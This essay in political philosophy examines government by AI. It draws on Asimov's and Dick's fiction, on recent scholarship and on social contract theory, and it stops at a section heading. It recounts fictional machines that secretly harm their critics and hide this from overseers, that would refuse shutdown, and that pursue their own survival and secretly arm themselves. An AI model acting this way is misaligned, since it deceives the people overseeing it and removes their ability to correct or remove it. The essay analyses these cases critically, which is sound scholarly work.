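In a story Asimov published in 1950, Byerley is head of the world government by 2052. Four great computers, called the Machines, each manage the economy of one region. They have ended famine and unemployment, but small things have begun to go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a plant in Tientsin is laying off workers. Byerley finds that the errors have hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. He suspects its members of sabotaging the system by disobeying the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement.

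Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence, which does a little harm to a few individuals. According to Shmoop's study guide, *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, she explains that the Machines serve all humanity and have therefore widened the First Law so that no Machine may harm humanity or, by doing nothing, allow it to come to harm.

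Byerley holds an elected office and his government relies on the Machines, so they have a kind of indirect authorisation to run the economy. But nobody authorised them to decide who may hold an influential job. They gained that power by reinterpreting a rule that their designers had written for a different purpose, which makes them more like Wiener's genie than his monkey's paw.

Citizens cannot find out what the Machines have done, because the Machines keep their purpose secret to avoid anger and resistance. This meets Dubarle's condition of ignorance, although the Machines' motive is kind. Even Byerley learns of it only because Calvin works it out. His plan to suppress the Society would be harsher on its members, and Asimov deserves credit for not comparing the Machines with an ideal human government. But a ban would be public, so the Society's members could denounce it and campaign to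 reverse it. An engineer who loses his post through what looks like an ordinary production error cannot appeal, because he has no reason to suspect that his removal was deliberate.

Taking the power back would be harder still. A robot must obey an order, including an order to shut down, unless it conflicts with the First Law. If a Machine calculates that humanity would suffer without it, the laws require it to disobey, and its reason to refuse grows stronger the better it governs. People would then be unable to revoke its power, even if the Machine was working correctly and had no wish to rule.

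Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people have always been at the mercy of the weather, economic forces and war. But people who suffer a drought can still argue about what to do, act on what they decide, and change their minds if it fails. The Machines now make those choices too. Calvin has a point that self-government was always limited, but that would justify the Machines only if a limited power were worth nothing.

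### Two readings of Asimov

Sims (2016), in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, finds Asimov's stories optimistic, though a reader might expect horror. He concludes that Asimov ultimately favours rule by robots because Asimov trusts their objective laws more than shifting human moral judgements. Sims also recalls that the stories appeared soon after Hiroshima, when a world without war might have seemed worth any sacrifice. Asimov's account of his own motives, which Clarke quotes, fits this reading, since he says he had grown tired of the stock plot in which robots destroy their creators.

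Deseret News (2026) presents "The Evitable Conflict" more as a warning about misplaced trust. Everyone relies on Machines that supposedly never make mistakes, and then the Machines start to glitch. The 2004 film *I, Robot* went further and turned the idea into a villain, a central computer that seizes control of people to protect them.

Sims is probably right about Asimov's sympathies, since Calvin, Asimov's most admired expert, is delighted. The plot is still alarming. Byerley at first believes that the Machines have a fault, which an engineer could repair, but he discovers that they are working well and that their opponents have lost their jobs because of it. Sims is also uneasy about the bargain. He notes that a machine that puts preventing harm above obedience can overrule its voters, and that people give up representation and accountability in exchange for Asimov's peace.

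### "Vulcan's Hammer": a ruling computer and a revolt

Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) begins from a similar bargain. After a world war, an organisation called Unity governs the planet through a series of computers, and the latest, Vulcan 3, sets policy. According to the plot summary, Vulcan 3 is objective and unbiased and should have been the perfect ruler. Sims reports that the Vulcans' logic has freed the world from war and poverty. A movement called the Healers still wants to overthrow the computers.

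The people living under this arrangement have no regular way to renew or refuse it, whatever agreement first created it. Unity also controls education from childhood. When a girl asks Jason Dill, the managing director, whether he really believes that a machine is better than a man, he bars her from school to keep her from unsettling the other children. If the citizens seem content, that is little evidence of their consent, because Unity has removed the people who might have given them other ideas.

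Dill also controls some of what the computer knows. On the advice of the older Vulcan 2, he keeps Vulcan 3 ignorant of the Healers, for fear that it would order mass executions. Vulcan 2 has its own motive for this advice, because it helped to create the movement out of fear of being replaced. For a while, the supposedly impartial ruler governs on information that a human official and a rival machine have selected, much as Wiener would have predicted. The arrangement fails when Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data and secretly builds flying weapons. By then, besides peace, it is pursuing its own survival, which nobody had asked it to do.

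Citizens cannot check Vulcan 3's decisions. In Sims's account, one of the rebels' complaints is that the machine has a full picture of the world that no human being has ever had or will have. That is a reason to trust its conclusions, but it is also why nobody can tell when they are wrong. Removing the machine takes a war, in which William Barris, a Unity director, defects to the Healers and helps them destroy it. He and the Healers agree to keep computers as tools under human control and to give working people a share in politics.

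Sims thinks most Americans would side with Barris and regard protection by a robot as itself a harm. This also causes trouble for Asimov's Machines, which must not harm humanity. If losing control of one's own government is a harm, they have to count that loss against everything they achieve. They avoid this problem by keeping people unaware of the loss, which works only if the harm lies in knowing about the loss and not in the loss itself, as Barris would argue.

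### What a story can establish

A story can refute the claim that two things always occur together by describing, without contradiction, a world that has only one of them. "The Evitable Conflict" describes a world with good government but no self-government. Its citizens have food, work and peace, but no control over the system that provides them. The story shows that governing people well is not the same as letting them govern themselves, even though its Machines never existed. Philosophers use even less realistic examples to argue for machine rule.

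A story cannot show how a real machine would behave, because the author decides how the fictional one behaves. Asimov assumes that robots cannot break their laws and that the Machines calculate correctly, while Dick assumes that a computer built to keep the peace will come to fear for its own existence. Both start with a world that has turned to computers to escape conflict, but they reach opposite conclusions because they gave their machines different traits. Counting the stories on each side does not help either. A computer that governs competently makes a dull novel, so machine government may fail more often in fiction than it would in life.

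Stories are better evidence about the people who write and read them. Triclot argues that Dubarle's fantasy helped the French imagine what the new calculators were for, and also reflected how French engineers already thought about them. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his machine on the organisation of an office of human calculators. The project failed in 1952. By September 1950, Dubarle himself was telling readers of the magazine *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

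Fiction also gives its readers knowledge that citizens would not have. Readers of "The Evitable Conflict" accept that the Machines act for humanity's good because Calvin says so and Asimov makes her right. Byerley has only a list of small economic errors and the news that the Machines' opponents keep losing their positions. He would have the same evidence if the Machines were removing their critics to stay in power, as Vulcan 3 tries to do. A real official in Byerley's position would need some other way to find out, and the Machines would still be managing the economy in the meantime.

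## A hypothetical machine that governs better than elected politicians

Philosophers can assume away Byerley's doubt about the Machines' motives and ask what would still be wrong with a machine that governed well. Lechterman does this by supposing that the "algocrat", the ruler in his version of algocracy, gets better results than any elected government. Unlike data democracy, the algocrat could overrule citizens whose wishes it judged unjust, for instance if most people in a town wanted to keep a minority out of the local schools.

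The algocrat forms its judgements by reading everything that anyone has digitised, from Confucius to patents and restaurant menus. This record is lopsided, since societies have preserved some groups' work more carefully than others', and there is far more poor recent material than older work. Lechterman replies that a truly intelligent machine would also have read the critics of these biases and could correct for them. This is a generous assumption, because the critics disagree, and reading them all does not settle who is right. But it keeps engineering problems out of the argument, so any objection that remains would apply even to an algocrat that made no mistakes, and better engineering could not remove it.

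### Judging governments by their results

Instrumentalists defend democracy because democratic countries tend to respect rights, settle conflicts peacefully, prosper and limit inequality. Lechterman argues that if the algocrat did all this better, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand it power. The instrumentalist can object that today's AI is biased and easy to hack, or that advanced AI might develop a survival instinct and manipulate people. But these are reasons to wait until engineers have solved the problems, and then the obligation would apply.

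Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a country gradually handing over its government to an AI. The AI, called Landru after a ruling computer in *Star Trek*, drafts laws using surveys and social media. Its drafts are so good that politicians stop writing their own. When one politician ignores Landru's advice, with bad results, angry citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. Slater grants that Landru could respond to changes in public opinion without waiting for an election, give everyone's views equal weight and cost less than a parliament. Anyone who judges a political system only by its responsiveness and the quality of its policies should therefore prefer Landru, but Slater concludes that these two standards are incomplete.

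Instrumentalists can compare whole systems, including what happens when each one fails, which is a better reply than pointing to current faults. Suppose that a year of democratic government is worth 100 points and a year under the algocrat is worth 110, but each year there is a 1% chance that the algocrat fails permanently, after which every year is worth 20. By the twelfth year, the expected value of a year under the algocrat has fallen below 100. After about 23 years, the expected total is also lower than it would have been under democracy. If citizens could restore elected government after one bad year, the algocrat would have the higher expected value every year. So instrumentalists have a strong reason to care whether citizens can remove the algocrat, even if they don't value self-government for its own sake.

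This reply works against any machine people might actually build, but not against one that cannot fail. Against a perfect algocrat, instrumentalists could add that taking part in politics educates people, so citizens with nothing to decide would become less capable. But that loss is itself an outcome of how people are governed, and a machine that correctly identified the common good would take it into account. It might leave citizens some decisions for practice, but they would then govern themselves only as far as the machine allowed.

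### A ruler without social rank

On the equality view, giving some people more political power than others treats them as wiser or worthier. Lechterman doubts that this objection to kings and oligarchs applies to the algocrat. The machine is not a person, has no social life and wants no privileges, and all citizens would have the same rank beneath it. It might also reduce some hierarchies. An official with discretion to grant or refuse a permit has power over the applicant, and software that applied a fixed rule would remove that power.

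The best reply is Wiener's point that a governing machine gives power to the people behind it. An engineer who could change how much weight the algocrat gives to liberty would have more power than most prime ministers without ever standing for election. Unlike the machine, she would live among the other citizens and could enjoy her position. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, notes that a few technology companies control almost every stage of AI development, from computing infrastructure to training data, with little public oversight. Stone and Mittelstadt worry even about GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used ChatGPT to answer questions about British government services, because it gave OpenAI some control over how people deal with the state, and an algocrat would give its maker far more control.

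Defenders of the algocrat could change the example so that its designers are dead, the state owns the hardware, and no single person can alter the program. The complaint about hidden superiors would then be much weaker. This algocrat would be compatible with equality if equality requires only that nobody stands above anybody else, but not if it requires that everyone has an equal share of power, because citizens would have no power. Someone who takes the second view needs to explain why having a share matters when nobody else has a larger one, and the obvious explanation is that people should control their own lives.

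### Laws that citizens did not make

Slater illustrates the autonomy defence by comparing the public to an employer whose assistant makes an important decision without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she would have made the same decision, because it was hers to make. Lechterman describes a similar loss for a whole society. If citizens had no part in making their laws, they might feel like strangers in the world those laws created, even if every law served their interests. Alnemr makes a related complaint about algorithms in welfare and criminal justice, building on the political theorist Cristina Lafont's case against "shortcuts" that bypass citizens in public decisions.

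In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) thinks that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to decide correctly, fail when the ruler is an AI. His new objection is that such rule leaves a people too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement. For instance, if a machine abolished slavery on its first day in power, the result would be just as good as if the people had abolished it after decades of campaigning, but they would have achieved nothing admirable together.

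The same example shows the limits of the objection. Enslaved people would rather be free decades earlier, and it would be monstrous to ask them to wait so that their masters could improve their moral record. The objection is much more persuasive when less is at stake. A country might reasonably accept slightly worse bus timetables or tax rules in order to work them out itself.

Sceptics can also doubt that citizens make their laws now. Most people have never read the tax code, and many voted against the party that wrote it. A defender of autonomy can answer that citizens may regard a law as partly theirs if they could have opposed it and can still campaign to repeal it. The algocrat's laws would not be theirs even in this sense, because the algocrat could consider their objections without being bound by them. Lechterman leaves open how much this matters and suspects that many people would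 give up their say in exchange for much less injustice. The autonomy defence therefore shows that algocracy would involve a real loss, but not that the loss would always outweigh the benefits.

### Who decides what "better" means?

Citizens disagree about what "better" government means. Suppose that a machine takes over economic policy, and unemployment falls from 6% to 4% while inflation rises from 2% to 5%. Ann thinks that a point of unemployment is as bad as two points of inflation. By that measure, the two-point fall in unemployment outweighs the three-point rise in inflation, so she thinks the machine governs better than the politicians did. Ben accepts the same figures but thinks that a point of each is equally bad, so he thinks the machine governs worse.

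Schmidt and Sorota argue in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* that algorithms can optimise efficiency but cannot decide between competing values. In one sense they can, because a program can easily contain a number for how much inflation a job is worth, but it is hard to show that the number is right. A chess program can prove it is better by winning, because chess players agree on what counts as a win. Citizens have little reason to think a machine wiser than themselves if its judgements about justice match what they already believe, and if its judgements surprise them, they can't tell whether it is wiser or mistaken.

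A machine's explanations might help show that it governs better, since good arguments sometimes change people's minds, and a machine that regularly persuaded its critics would earn some trust. But a skilled persuader can also win people over to a mistake. Agreement about extreme cases helps more, because almost everyone would prefer a government that prevented famine and took no bribes. A machine that achieved this without making anyone worse off would be better by nearly any standard. Most political choices are harder because they help some people and harm others.

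Instrumentalist democrats have a similar difficulty. They often say that people know best what is good for them, and so will be better off if they have a say. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which discusses who should set the values that AI systems follow, points out that this claim could be about what is typically true or about a particular case. Either way, its supporters have to show that people would be better off, so they too need a standard for "better". Elections have a practical advantage because voters don't have to agree on that standard beforehand. Ann and Ben can each vote by their own. The result lets the country act while they disagree, though it does not show which of them is right.

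### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, avoids part of this problem by leaving the goals to people. Citizens or politicians decide what a good society is, and AI devises and carries out the policies to achieve it. His argument has three premises. The first is that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values. The second is that the policies that best meet that standard should be enacted. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra does not claim that the AI of 2020 could do this, and says his argument fails if AI never can.

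To set the technology aside, he imagines that a society has found a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has beaten human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. People can test the box because they supply its goals. They can check whether it has reduced road deaths as they asked, but no comparable test would show that the algocrat had correctly decided what justice requires.

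Sætra considers five objections to using AI in this way. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live well. He replies that few people take much part now, and that politics might be easier to understand and join if it were confined to basic values. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. This is encouraging, but helping to design a food delivery service is very different from helping to run a country.

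Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they participate in it. Sætra's main answer is that they would participate by setting the goals. He also appeals to Hobbes, for whom a government gets its legitimacy from a contract that gives people security, whoever governs. That appeal addresses what makes a government legitimate, but the objection, as Sætra words it, is about whether people see it as legitimate. Hobbes may also support Sætra's case less than he seems to, because *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation even more than Hobbes's Leviathan, the sovereign to whom people submit for the sake of peace.

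Some critics say that computers should not make decisions about people's wellbeing because they are incapable of morality. Sætra answers that this would rule out driverless cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine without morals cannot be corrupted either. His examples show that a complete ban would go too far, but everyone wants a car to brake for a pedestrian. A critic could still object to machines making decisions that favour some people over others, such as raising the pension age. Many political decisions are of this kind.

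Sætra thinks the deeper issue is accountability. A politician can answer for officials she controls, but she would not control the machine in the same way. He suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or creating a human council to supervise the AI and answer for it. The council is more promising because voters cannot dismiss a company at the next election, even if suing it might compensate people who lost money under a bad policy.

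His conclusion depends on three safeguards:

- People must keep democratic control of society's basic goals.
- They must supervise the AI for bias and other unintended effects, because its makers have values of their own and usually want to make a profit.
- They must be able to intervene, scale the system back or do without it if it fails. Sætra points out that the Covid-19 pandemic confused many models trained on normal behaviour.

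For the last safeguard to work, the country would have to pay officials to practise a job the machine normally does. Citizens would also have to be willing to use the safeguard. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to reconsider its legitimacy.

Democratic control of the goals is hard to secure because goals and means do not separate cleanly. Sætra suggests that AI could set speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. But lower limits usually save lives and cost time, so someone must first decide how many hours of delay are acceptable to prevent one death. If the council makes every such decision, it still does most of the political work. If it leaves them to the machine, the machine chooses between values, a choice Sætra wanted to reserve for people. He accepts that technical questions are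 also political, and his system would work best where the council can settle a few trade-offs clearly in advance.

### Danaher on decisions that nobody can follow

Sætra gives the least weight to the objection that nobody would understand the machine's decisions. He says politicians often cannot follow their experts' reasoning, and people may not need to know how policies work if they achieve their goals. In the 2026 handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bertsou and colleagues find that rule by experts and rule by AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand and question, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

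Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives the fullest argument that this matters. He uses the word "algocracy" more broadly than Lechterman does, to include systems in which people still make the final decision but algorithms organise the information and limit what people can do with it. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy. If results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get those results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks citizens must be able to understand and accept the reasons for the power over them. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely than experts to fail this test.

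Danaher uses the example of an Amazon warehouse. Traditional warehouses keep books with books and toys with toys, so workers can learn where things are. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, and it has to guide workers to the items because no one could remember the locations. The workers understand the system's purpose and may well approve of it, but they cannot find the items without it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make people similarly dependent on algorithms for public decisions.

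Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions are good. Danaher does not require citizens to understand every line of code. But if a program selects people for tax audits, telling them that it finds likely evaders is not enough. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, because treating them as moral equals means giving them reasons they can assess.

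Three things make it difficult to explain an algorithm's results. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may be unable to interpret. A new program also usually depends on many older ones, so understanding it in isolation may not explain the result.

Danaher does not think people should simply refuse to use such systems. Software can detect tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and it might be less prejudiced than human officials, although it can also copy their prejudices. He therefore tests four remedies that might keep the benefits while allowing people to understand and take part in decisions.

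The most familiar safeguard is a legal right to human review. A 1995 European Union directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Review fails if the reviewer cannot interpret the system. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might narrow the gap between specialists and other citizens, but people who were slightly cleverer still could not follow a calculation over billions of data points. Danaher also considers letting citizens record and monitor officials, as officials monitor them. He rejects this because people who cannot interpret the data they already have will gain little from collecting more.

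Danaher's last remedy is to give everyone an AI assistant to explain the other algorithms. When he wrote, this was mostly a proposal, but millions of people now use chatbots that could attempt it. His main objections still apply. Citizens depend on whoever makes the assistant, and companies and governments have far more data than any individual. He also notes that in chess teams of a person and a computer, top players could be a handicap because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. A citizen who gets the best results by deferring to her assistant does not understand the decision any better than before. Danaher thinks the most viable solution might combine review with some form of enhancement, but he is not confident it would arrive in time.

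Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher relies too heavily on opacity. He holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it results in rulers violating their obligations to the public and the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another reason to call their rule illegitimate. This fairly challenges the claim that opacity is always wrong in itself, but it does less to excuse the people who use opaque systems. If a council lets a program stop a disabled woman's benefits, the council owes her an explanation, even if the program may not. If the council cannot give her one because nobody understands the program, it has failed in its duty.

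### Choosing a central bank governor

These arguments are mainly about laws and policies, and may not apply equally to appointments. A central bank governor is a useful test. In many democracies, elected politicians set the bank's aims by law and choose its governor, who then helps to set interest rates without taking orders from them. This arrangement is close to Sætra's technocracy, but with human technocrats. People who insist that only elected representatives should make laws often accept it, so they already allow an unelected official to help make decisions that affect people's mortgages.

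For an instrumentalist, software that chose the governor would be harder to test than software that set the interest rate. The bank sets rates several times a year, so a record builds up fairly quickly. If a governor serves for eight years, a century yields only about twelve appointments, and nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done. Even if people could find out, software that was no better than a coin toss at picking the better of two finalists would have about a 7% chance of being right at least nine times out of twelve. A government could test the software on past appointments instead, but it would still have to guess how the rejected candidates would have done.

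The equality defence is stronger here than it was against the algocrat. A machine that sets interest rates itself may be nobody's social superior, but one that appoints a governor gives a person power over her fellow citizens, along with a salary and a high position. Citizens have a roughly equal, if indirect, say in giving her that power when an elected president appoints her, but they may have none when the machine does. This would matter less if elected politicians had set the selection criteria and could dismiss her. Civil services have long hired clerks by examination, and few people think this makes the examiners a ruling class.

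The autonomy defence is stronger the more the governor is free to decide. Citizens can regard a 2% inflation target as their own if parliament chose it and can change it, even if software picks the person who pursues it. But suppose the law requires the bank to pursue both stable prices and high employment, as American law does, but does not specify how to weigh them. One candidate, like Ann, would accept 5% inflation to reduce unemployment, and the other, like Ben, would not. Choosing between them means choosing between Ann's values and Ben's, so the case for letting citizens or their representatives make the law is also a case for letting them choose the governor. That case would be much weaker for a land registrar whose duties the law sets out in detail.

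Danaher's demand for comprehensible reasons is easier to meet when software nominates an official than when it sets an interest rate. Even if nobody could explain why the software had nominated a candidate, a legislature could question her in public about how she would weigh jobs against prices, and reject her if it disliked her answers. Elected politicians would then keep the final choice, provided they were willing to reject some of the software's nominees.

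## A hypothetical referendum that hands appointments to a machine

Suppose a country votes on whether an algorithm should fill every public office for the next twenty years. The campaign is honest, turnout is high, and the proposal wins by 60% to 40%. From then on, software picks the legislators, ministers, judges and auditors from citizens willing to serve. These officials govern in the ordinary way, but nobody elects them, and the law provides no way to end the scheme early.

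The referendum is awkward for the social contract half of the argument against appointment by algorithm. Premise 7 is that citizens have not authorised an algorithm to make political appointments, or cannot do so, but the citizens in this case have apparently voted to authorise one. Critics must therefore show either that this vote was not enough to authorise the algorithm or that no vote could be. The classic writers on the social contract wrote in detail about which powers people can give away and on what terms, although they had kings and parliaments in mind.

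### Hobbes on authors and actors

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes borrows his account of representation from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts for someone else, the author, who owns what the actor says and does. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor can get it only from someone who already has it. An ambassador who signs a treaty binds her government as if it had signed for itself, but only if she stays within her instructions.

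Hobbes says that even a hospital or a bridge can have a representative, such as an overseer who acts in its name. But inanimate things cannot be authors, meaning they cannot give anyone authority, so the overseer of a bridge gets his from the people who own or govern it. Hobbes treats pagan gods the same way. Officials once held property in a god's name, but their authority came from the state.

If software counts as inanimate, an algorithm would have no authority to pass on to the judges it names. But as the bridge example suggests, the judges could get their authority from the citizens, who agreed to accept whomever the software named, just as jurors get theirs from the law and not from the drum that holds their names. On this reading, Hobbes does not rule the scheme out, but the citizens could not blame the software for what their judges do, since they authorized it themselves.

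How much voters have to own depends on the terms of the vote. Hobbes says that people who give a representative unlimited authority own everything he does, while people who set limits own only what they commissioned. The difference matters because, as Rahwan (2017) warns in *Society-in-the-Loop*, an algorithm that learns from experience may shift its trade-offs in ways its programmers never intended. Voters might approve a program that favours experienced candidates and find, by its tenth year, that it favours obedient ones. The later appointments may fall outside the commission if voters set limits, but if they set none, they have authorised appointments that nobody described to them.

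### Locke on power held in trust

Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), says that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people delegated to it only the power to make laws, "and not to make Legislators". If a parliament passed a statute letting software choose its members, Locke would say that it had given away a power it did not own. But the people themselves voted in the referendum, and in the same passage he says that they alone may decide who holds the lawmaking power. Elsewhere in the book he even allows a majority to set up a monarchy or an oligarchy, for life or for a fixed term. An appointing algorithm with a twenty-year limit seems a smaller grant of power than a monarchy.

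In the chapter *Of the Dissolution of Government*, Locke argues that a government dissolves if a prince changes the electors or the way of electing without the people's consent and against their common interest. This argument would count against a president who introduced the algorithm by decree or rigged the referendum, but not against a fair referendum, which supplies the consent. It might still apply later if the company that maintained the software quietly changed its criteria, because the company would then be picking legislators in a way the people had never approved.

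Locke also attacks rulers who fill an assembly with people who have promised how they will vote, because representatives are supposed to decide after debate. Software that could predict candidates' votes might produce a similar legislature without bribing or threatening anyone.

Locke would object mainly to the twenty-year lock. The *Second Treatise of Government* describes lawmaking power as a trust that people grant for a purpose, keeping a "supreme power" to remove or alter the legislature if it betrays that purpose. No clause in a referendum could cancel this power. Locke adds that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, since telling them to protect their liberty is little use once they are enslaved. Citizens without elections could still revolt, but he observes that people put up with a great deal before they do. A Lockean could therefore accept the algorithm,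 but would insist on a lawful way to remove it.

### Rousseau on laws and officials

Rousseau seems at first to be the scheme's firmest opponent. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he holds that law must express the general will, the citizens' shared will for the common good rather than the sum of their private wishes. He argues that people can transfer their power to someone else but not their will. A people may say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. If it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people and acquires a master. For the same reason, he denies that elected deputies can make laws on the people's behalf, and he says the English are free only while electing their parliament.

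Accepting a machine's choices for twenty years sounds like just such a promise, but Rousseau's ban on transferring the general will may not cover it, because he separates choosing officials from making laws. In his account, people set up a government by first passing a law that settles its form and then naming the magistrates, the officials who will carry out the laws. He classes the naming as an act of government rather than a law, because a law applies to everyone and an appointment concerns a particular person.

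He also accepts that a state can fill offices by lot. He thinks public office in a true democracy is a burden, which a lottery can impose fairly because no person chooses who must serve. For posts that need special talents, such as military commands, he prefers election. A supporter of the referendum could argue that the citizens have passed a general law and that the software merely applies it to individuals, as a lottery would. But unlike a fair lottery, the software does not give everyone the same chance. It uses criteria that somebody chose, and a requirement such as a law degree excludes most citizens.

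Even if the comparison holds, it covers only the people who carry out the laws. The referendum also lets the software choose the legislators. Rousseau would object to that, but he would also object to electing them, so he offers little support for keeping ordinary elections. He might accept a country where software chose the officials and the citizens themselves voted on the laws, provided they could reconsider the arrangement. He wanted the people to meet regularly and begin by voting separately on whether to keep the form of government and whether to leave the present officials in charge.

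### Mill and Rawls on giving up a choice

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against using freedom to end freedom. Mill thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally let people make their own bargains because we value their freedom, and this bargain ends it. By the same reasoning, a majority should not be able to abolish voting by referendum.

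The citizens give up much less than the slave does, though. They can still speak, work and move as they like, and they get their votes back after twenty years. Mill accepts that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom, and a soldier who enlists for several years limits it drastically. But the referendum is worse than Mill's contract in one respect, because the 60% give away the votes of everyone who disagreed with them as well as their own, while the man who sells himself gives away only his own freedom.

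In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. A real referendum cannot settle that, because graduates, for example, might vote for the software if they expected it to favour them. Behind the veil, nobody would know whether they were a graduate. Rawls thinks that people in this position would first secure equal basic liberties, including the right to vote and to stand for office, and would not trade them for greater prosperity. They would probably refuse to let software fill the legislature, however good its choices were. They might let it fill administrative posts if everyone had a fair chance of getting one.

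A supporter of the scheme may find it strange that an imaginary refusal should outweigh an actual yes vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related complaint, that nobody may impose an arrangement on people just because they would agree to it in imaginary circumstances. Rawls can answer that a real majority may be exploiting its numbers, as the graduates would be. That answer is less persuasive if the yes voters expected no special advantage.

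### Five theories and a hybrid

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare how governments now use AI with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They ask what makes authority legitimate in each theory and whether it requires consent that is explicit, tacit (as when someone stays in a country and uses its roads) or hypothetical. Working from the texts and current practice, without new data, they conclude that the use of AI in government falls short by all five standards. They also conclude that no single theory adequately addresses opaque systems that private companies run across national borders.

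A referendum would correct some of the faults they find, but not all of them.

| Theory | What Chung and Schiff find lacking | What the referendum changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A clearly responsible authority | The citizens authorise the scheme, but nobody answers for the software unless the law names someone |
| Locke | Protection of rights, and consent that people can withdraw | The citizens consent, but cannot withdraw their consent for twenty years |
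| Rousseau | Rules that the citizens made themselves | The citizens make one rule and then no more |
| Rawls | Fair results, and reasons that everyone can assess | This depends on the software's criteria and explanations |
| Nozick | Real alternatives for people who object | The losing 40% have none |

Chung and Schiff propose taking one principle from each theory. Every public AI system would have a legally accountable authority, decisions that people can reverse when rights are at stake, a role for citizens in its design, tests for fairness, and practical alternatives for those who do not want to use it. This is a sensible checklist for designers, but it offers no way to resolve conflicts between the theories. Rousseau's principle might favour the 60% who made the rule, while Nozick's might favour the 40% who want no part of it.

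They would also measure perceived legitimacy by regularly asking people whether they consider a system fair. If 80% of citizens were still happy with the algorithm in year twelve, that would be good news, but they would have no lawful way to dismiss it if they changed their minds the next year.

### Slater's argument from authorisation

The previous section described how Slater uses the example of an assistant who makes decisions without asking his employer. The example supports a longer argument that a society should not hand its policies to an AI such as Landru, even if the policies are excellent:

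1. A person is autonomous only if she decides for herself what is valuable and shapes her life through decisions for which she is responsible. Slater takes this account from the philosopher Ben Colburn.
2. A group such as a nation can be autonomous in a similar way, if the group as a whole controls its own affairs.
3. A group is responsible for a decision only if the decision is recognisably its own and the group can fairly bear the consequences.
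4. For that, the group must authorise its important decisions and know something about their content and the reasons for them.
5. Autonomy is a feature of a long stretch of life and not of a single moment, so the group must keep authorising decisions over time.
6. A society that leaves all its policies to an AI does not do this. It therefore loses autonomy, even if the AI adopts exactly the policies that the society would have chosen.

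Step 2 is the least secure. Slater acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether a group can really believe or want anything. He relies on the way people talk, such as saying that the UK voted the Conservatives out in 2024, but people also say that markets are nervous. The argument might still work without a literal group mind if each citizen has an interest in sharing control over the decisions that shape her life.

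One reply is that a referendum authorises the machine to make appointments. In Slater's story, the citizens vote to put Landru in charge, so Slater cannot object that nobody asked them. He addresses this kind of case by changing his example of the assistant. In the new version, the employer has told the assistant that he may make important decisions for her. He no longer wrongs her by making them, but she may still feel that something is missing, because she has not made them herself.

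After the referendum, the citizens are in this employer's position. They have given the algorithm the right to decide, and they have no part in the decisions that follow. That may be a serious loss, but they chose it, and it does not show that their officials have no right to their posts. So far, Slater's argument gives citizens a reason to vote no, but it does not show that a yes vote authorises nothing.

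Slater also counts voting for representatives as a form of authorisation, but an elected government makes thousands of decisions, including most appointments, that voters never hear about. If a vote for a president authorises the ministers she picks, a vote for an algorithm might authorise the ministers it picks. Slater's best answer to this objection is that authorisation must be regular and informed. He imagines a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He declines to say exactly how often would be enough, but insists that the public needs more than an occasional say. If the vote were held every twenty years, a citizen who can vote from age 18 to 78 would get about three chances to judge the algorithm, compared with a dozen general elections held every five years.

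The demand for information is harder to meet. Voters in the referendum approve a method before it has produced any names, whereas voters electing a president can ask whom she would appoint. Slater thinks the public must have access to an AI's reasons for favouring one policy over the alternatives, though it is enough if some people understand the explanation and pass it on to the rest. The same standard would apply to appointments, so if the software could not explain why it chose B over A as auditor, the citizens would not have authorised B's appointment in Slater's sense, even if they repeatedly voted to keep the software.

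### Decisions that no vote can delegate

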